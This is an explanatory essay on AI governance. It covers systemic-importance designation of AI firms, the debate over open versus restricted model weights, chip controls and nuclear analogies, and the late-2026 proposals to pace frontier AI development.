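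The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores banks on size, links with other institutions, lack of substitutes, complexity and cross-border activity. The five categories count equally, so a bank's score is roughly its average share of the world total across them. State Street is on the list of systemically important banks although it is much smaller than banks such as JPMorgan Chase, largely because it looks after tens of trillions of dollars of other people's investments and few firms could take over the work. However, the Committee caps the score for lack of substitutes at 5%, so a bank with 15% in that category and 1% in each of the others scores 1.8% instead of 3.8%.

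Size would be the easiest measure to apply to AI, since Epoch AI already estimates computing power and several firms count users. But size alone is a poor guide to how far a failure would spread. Congressional staff estimated that even if Continental Illinois, a large US bank, had not been rescued, direct losses would have made few of the banks exposed to it insolvent. The EU's AI Act also emphasises size. As adopted in 2024, its criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk include training computation, capabilities and numbers of users, but not how hard the model would be to replace.

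The importance of a link is harder to measure. Cen and colleagues record which organisations deal with one another, but a link may represent a small trial or a system that a hospital needs every hour. To tell the difference, regulators would have to ask customers which essential services would stop without the supplier, and how soon.

Lack of substitutes seems the most useful criterion, and regulators could test it. They could have a bank or hospital switch off its main AI model for a day and record how long the replacement takes to work properly. Replacing an assistant that drafts letters might take minutes, while replacing an agent that a company has spent a year connecting to its accounts might take weeks. Regulators have little reason to copy the Basel Committee's cap when they assess AI.

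In November 2025, European financial regulators named 19 technology suppliers as critical to the financial sector, under a law whose criteria include how easily customers could replace a supplier. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that uses an AI model through one of those clouds is only partly covered, because supervisors can inspect the data centre more easily than the model's behaviour.

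AI would also need two criteria that matter less for banks: what a company's strongest internal system can do, and how few people can direct it. A small laboratory with no customers could qualify on these, though it would score close to zero on size, links and substitutes. The obligations would differ as well. A designated supplier might have to test each update on a small share of customers first and keep the previous version available, which would limit the damage from a faulty model. Controls on who can use an unreleased system would do more to guard against a dangerous chief executive.

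Designation has its own risks. Customers may take it as a promise of rescue and rely on the company even more. It can also encourage a firm to shrink, as happened with GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, which sold most of its businesses and lost its US designation in 2016. That was arguably a success, but an AI developer might instead split into several companies that all run the same model. Each company would then score lower, while their customers would still depend on the same model.

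## Is it safer to spread powerful AI widely or keep it in few hands?

Naming an AI company as systemically important leaves open who should be able to use its strongest models. Restricting access lowers the number of potential attackers but adds to the power of those who control frontier AI, and wide release does the reverse. Suppose a developer has a model that could help someone design a dangerous virus. If the company keeps the model to itself, few small groups can misuse it, but the company's leaders have an ability that nobody outside can match. If it publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters), its leaders lose that advantage, but every small group gains the model.

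Few people defend either extreme. Most of the argument is about which capabilities to hold back and for how long.

### The case for restriction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, make a detailed case for restriction. They argue that threats can restrain rival states but that terrorists are less predictable, so governments must limit what terrorists can do. Governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smuggling, developers would guard the weights of their strongest models, and models open to the public would have filters, identity checks and compulsory safety tests.

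They expect each of these layers to fail sometimes. If three independent layers each stopped 80% of attempts, only 0.2³, or 0.8%, would get past all of them. Publishing the weights removes two layers, because nobody has to steal the model and users can strip out its filters. In this example, the remaining layer would let through 20% of attempts, 25 times as many as before.

Hendrycks and colleagues want an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. The agreement would leave most open-weight models legal. They do not propose keeping secrets from superpowers, which could take years and would force companies to dismiss many researchers. They write that at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. They think publishing a model's weights may be far more dangerous than a rival state stealing them,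 because publication gives terrorists the model permanently.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if power is concentrated, the few actors that hold powerful AI will restrain one another. A state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage its data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. It acknowledges that sabotage could escalate into a wider conflict. Rival states also have much less reason to intervene when a leader uses AI only against his own citizens.

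Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants narrower limits on open models. He wrote *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) in July, after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He said that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He worries more about dangerous open models than about closed ones, because developers can hardly monitor the use of open models and nobody can withdraw them. But he saw no point in banning American businesses from using them, since those businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

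Amodei would instead keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, have models tested, and crack down on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the output of a stronger one. He most fears that an authoritarian government will build the strongest AI, whether or not anyone publishes it. His argument for restriction therefore depends partly on who remains ahead, and is less persuasive to people who also distrust American companies or the American government.

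### The case for wide access

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should aim for resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They doubt that developers can prevent misuse, because a model usually lacks the context needed to recognise it. A marketing department and a fraudster might both request a friendly email that asks someone to open an attachment. The recipient's email provider is better placed to notice the fraud, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put more defences there. They also warn that keeping AI in few hands creates single points of failure.

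The example suits fraud better than disease. A company can filter billions of emails a day, but no filter works that fast against a new virus.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, takes the danger of misuse seriously but doubts that restriction can last. In her essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she points out that once one developer has reached a capability, others can reach it more and more cheaply. To stop them all, a government would need increasingly intrusive control over ordinary computing. She would rather use the time before a capability becomes widespread, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare society for it. In biology, for example, health authorities could improve the screening of DNA orders and the detection of outbreaks.

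Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants developers to favour technologies that help defenders more than attackers. His essay *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) recommends measures such as cleaner indoor air, early detection of epidemics and more secure software. These defences avoid part of the dilemma because nobody has to decide who can be trusted with them. Cleaner air protects people from a virus whether a cult or a government released it. But someone has to pay for them before an attack, and they would do little against a leader who already commands the police and a robot army.

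Technology companies have also argued for openness. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published on 24 July, compares open models to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet and many US military systems. The letter had 25 original signatories (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). Google and OpenAI soon signed too, leaving Anthropic as the only leading developer that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). On 1 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of the US House of Representatives that open models help researchers evaluate AI systems and their safety (EconoTimes, *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models*).

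Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model, while companies that sell access to closed models would gain customers if governments restricted open ones. But some uses of open models are clearly valuable. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, mentions the analysis of sensitive data and authorised security testing. A hospital, for example, can run an open model on its own computers without sending its patients' records to anyone.

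The comparison with open-source software has a weakness. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, its maintainers release a fix and most users want to install it. If someone finds that a published model helps people make weapons, its developer can release a safer version, but an attacker will keep the old one.

The software engineer Jake Gold would go much further than the industry letter. *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) proposes a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public, which he thinks would slow the race between them. Models used only internally would be exempt. This exemption could defeat the law's purpose, because a company could keep its best model in-house and sell only the drugs or software the model produced. Outsiders would have better models than they do now, but they might never get the most capable one.

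### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and only nine have them today. But this success depended on physical facts that do not apply to a trained model.

A simple nuclear bomb needs tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Producing the uranium takes large plants whose output inspectors can weigh, and stealing some leaves the owner with less. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. Someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in a little over two hours, and the owner would still have the original.

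The amount of uranium in a bomb has not shrunk much since the 1940s, whereas AI keeps getting cheaper. If the cost of training a model of a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that costs $1 billion today will cost about $4 million in five years. If the number of chips needed falls at the same rate, inspectors who begin by watching sites with 100,000 chips will by then have to watch sites with about 400, which is the intrusive control that Toner has in mind.

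Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also easier to separate than those of AI. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%, so inspectors can allow one and forbid the other. When an AI model helps a scientist understand why a virus spreads, no equivalent measurement shows what the scientist will do next.

The parallel partly holds for chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make and that anyone training a leading model needs in large numbers. Hendrycks and colleagues propose requiring sellers to obtain licences that name the recipients, and having officials visit data centres to check that the chips are still there. Chips could also report their own location. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that answers another computer's signal within two thousandths of a second must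 be within 300 kilometres of it. A smuggler could make the chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but could not make it seem closer.

They accept that some chips would still be smuggled. If smugglers had obtained 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, they would have had the equivalent of about 160,000 Nvidia H100s, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI used that December. That is enough for a serious project but probably not for the world's strongest model. Chip controls therefore work best against a government or company that needs enormous computing power. They do little against the hacker with a $5,000 AI bill, and even less against a biologist who needs one copy of a model for a few weeks.

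Some chip controls would also give their operators a new power. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that chips might need regular permission to keep running, so that they could be disabled remotely, like a stolen iPhone. Whoever issued that permission could switch off the chips used by a competitor or by a foreign country's hospitals. In 2025, Buterin proposed an emergency brake on AI designed to avoid this problem. Every large AI machine would need weekly approval from three international bodies, and each approval would apply to all the machines or to none, so nobody could single out an opponent.

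A treaty would also have to offer the excluded countries something. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons were promised help with civilian nuclear power, and the nuclear powers agreed to pursue disarmament. Countries without leading AI companies would probably want guaranteed access to useful models and some protection against those who kept the dangerous ones.

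### Where the two sides really disagree

The balance between attack and defence matters most, and it may differ between fields. Software makers can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can update human immune systems that quickly. Amodei thinks attackers may have the advantage in biology, and the proposed agreement on virologist-level models reflects the same concern. Someone could therefore consistently support publishing a model that is good at hacking and oppose publishing one that is good at virology. In practice, one model may be good at both, and leaving an ability out of an open model does not reliably keep it out.

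People also disagree about how long a dangerous capability can remain scarce. If open-weight models stay only about four months behind the best closed ones, restriction mainly delays wider access, and its value depends on what defenders do in that time. If chip controls stretched the gap to five years, restriction would protect much better against small groups. But it would also give those who control the closed models five years with a capability nobody else had, so the more effective the restriction is, the more it matters who can stop them from abusing it.

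Supporters of wide access doubt that anyone can restrain the few who would control powerful AI. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order shows that a government can restrain a leading company at short notice, but it leaves open who would restrain the government, and it shows that people in other countries can lose a model overnight without an explanation.

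The last disagreement is about which mistake people could undo. A company that wrongly withholds a model can publish it later, but one that wrongly publishes it cannot take it back. Suppose publication brings benefits worth 10 if a model is safe and harm worth 100 if it is dangerous, and there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous. Publishing it now is worth, on average,

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

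If six months of tests would reveal whether the model is dangerous, and the delay costs 2, then waiting is worth

0.95 × 10 − 2 = 7.5.

Waiting is better here, even though immediate publication would do more good than harm on average.

However, a seizure of power may be irreversible too. If there were a 1% chance that someone would use those six months of exclusive access to entrench themselves permanently, with a harm of 500, the value of waiting would fall to 2.5. Publishing immediately would then be better, as long as it prevented the seizure. Six months seems too short to seize power permanently with the models of 2026, but the calculation could change for a much stronger system kept secret for years.

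### Measures between the extremes

Some measures reduce both dangers, while others reduce one at the expense of the other.

| Measure | Danger from small groups | Power of controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for defenders | lower for a time | higher, because they choose the defenders |
| Identity checks for risky uses | lower, except with open-weight models | higher, because they hold the records |
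| Outside testing | lower if testers can stop a release | lower if it covers internal models |
| Several independent developers | higher, because more could leak or publish a model | lower |
| Two people to approve major acts | slightly lower | lower |
| Better public defences | lower | lower where the defences work |

Giving defenders a model first puts Toner's adaptation buffer into practice. Anthropic, for example, has separate versions for the public and for security organisations. If defenders used the stronger version to repair half of the remaining flaws every two months, only an eighth would be left after six months. But the company decides who counts as a defender, and a large American bank is likely to qualify before a small hospital in Kenya, even if the hospital needs more help. Publishing the criteria would limit this power, and so would setting a date on which access widens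 unless a regulator objects. However, it may never be safe to widen access to a model that could help make a biological weapon.

Identity checks work better when they cover only risky uses. Suppose a model has a million users, ten of whom want to make a weapon, and a check stops 90% of attackers but wrongly rejects 1% of everyone else. Checking everybody stops nine attackers and turns away about 10,000 innocent people. If only 5,000 people, including all ten attackers, ask for advanced help with virology, checking just those people stops the same nine and turns away about 50. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which verified virologists get help that new anonymous accounts do not. Attackers using stolen accounts would get around some of these checks. The company running the model would also have a list of who was studying what, which a government might demand.

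Testing by outsiders can reveal dangers that a company has overlooked or would prefer not to disclose. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to be involved because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is secret. Tests that cover only models about to go on sale miss the internal systems that give controllers their greatest advantage. Testers also need some way to enforce their conclusions, and the political scientist David Karpf criticizes Anthropic's arrangement with the evaluator METR for lacking one. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that banks respect their supervisors because the government backs those supervisors with serious penalties.

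Several independent developers make it harder for any one to dominate, but there are also more sets of weights to protect. If each developer has a 5% chance a year of having its weights stolen, the yearly chance of at least one theft is 5% with one developer and about 23% with five. Competition may also push each developer to spend less on security.

The nuclear safeguard of requiring two people to approve major acts carries over well to AI because it depends on human behaviour rather than on uranium. Suppose an executive has a 1% chance a year of giving a disastrous order. If an independent colleague would approve it one time in five, the risk falls to 0.2%. If the colleague owes his job to the executive and would approve it four times in five, the risk falls only to 0.8%. The same rule could stop an employee from publishing a model's weights out of conviction, one of the leaks that Hendrycks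 and colleagues fear. It is therefore one of the few restrictions that reduces both the danger of concentrating AI and the danger of spreading it, though it does nothing about models that are already public.

### The proposals of November 2026

Amodei argued in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that rules requiring companies to be open about their models were no longer enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which he published on 30 November 2026, outlined a US law that would require frontier companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block dangerous training, internal use or sales, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary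 or secret decisions.

The law would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next generation. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. Unlike most limits on public access, this rule would restrain the companies that control the models, which would otherwise benefit from their best model before anyone outside had seen it. The blocking power would move some control from companies to the government, which is safer only if courts and legislators can stop a president from using that power to favour an obedient company.

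Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that improves later ones. It also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Better protection makes theft less likely, so the delay may help keep dangerous capabilities scarce. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. That reduces the danger from small groups, but it widens the gap between the company and everyone else if its staff continue to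 use the models.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests. A rule that costs each company $20 million a year would take 0.04% of revenue from a company that earns $50 billion, but 20% from one that earns $100 million. Large companies might welcome such a rule because it hurts their smaller rivals more.

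The objection has some force, but parts of the plan count against it. The requirements target frontier companies, so small firms might escape them if legislators set the threshold well. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would probably have asked for the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and agrees with both of Amodei's positions.

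Sacks had already said in September that AI companies did not need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). That is true, but a company that slows down alone loses ground. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it.

Distrust of the companies can also be a reason for stricter rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf argues that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

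The table gives forecasters' estimates of how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the latest model from the same group, so its results don't independently confirm Lifland's.

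| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2–3 days, until dangerous capabilities | no estimate |
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks, until AI can do all AI research | 37 days, until superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months for a wait of 60–90 days, until AI can do all AI research | 126 days, until superintelligence |

Lifland calls the estimates for the waiting periods highly uncertain and thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. The training delay gains little time because Anthropic's other research continues. The waiting periods gain more because they apply to one model after another, but research continues during them too, with the best model already in use.

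In a simplified example, each new model makes research 50% faster, so 60 days of work with the old model would take 40 days with the new one. A 60-day wait for each new model would therefore delay research by 20 days per generation, or 120 days over six generations.

Some critics consider this far too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and wants the driver to stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says Anthropic's 14 days amount to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Lifland and his colleagues think it would take many years to make the risks very small. The American lead over China is much shorter, so they want AI research paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible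 and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

A 126-day delay would help more against some threats than others. Software makers could fix many flaws in that time and give customers a few weeks to install the fixes. But developing, testing and approving the first COVID-19 vaccines took more than twice as long.
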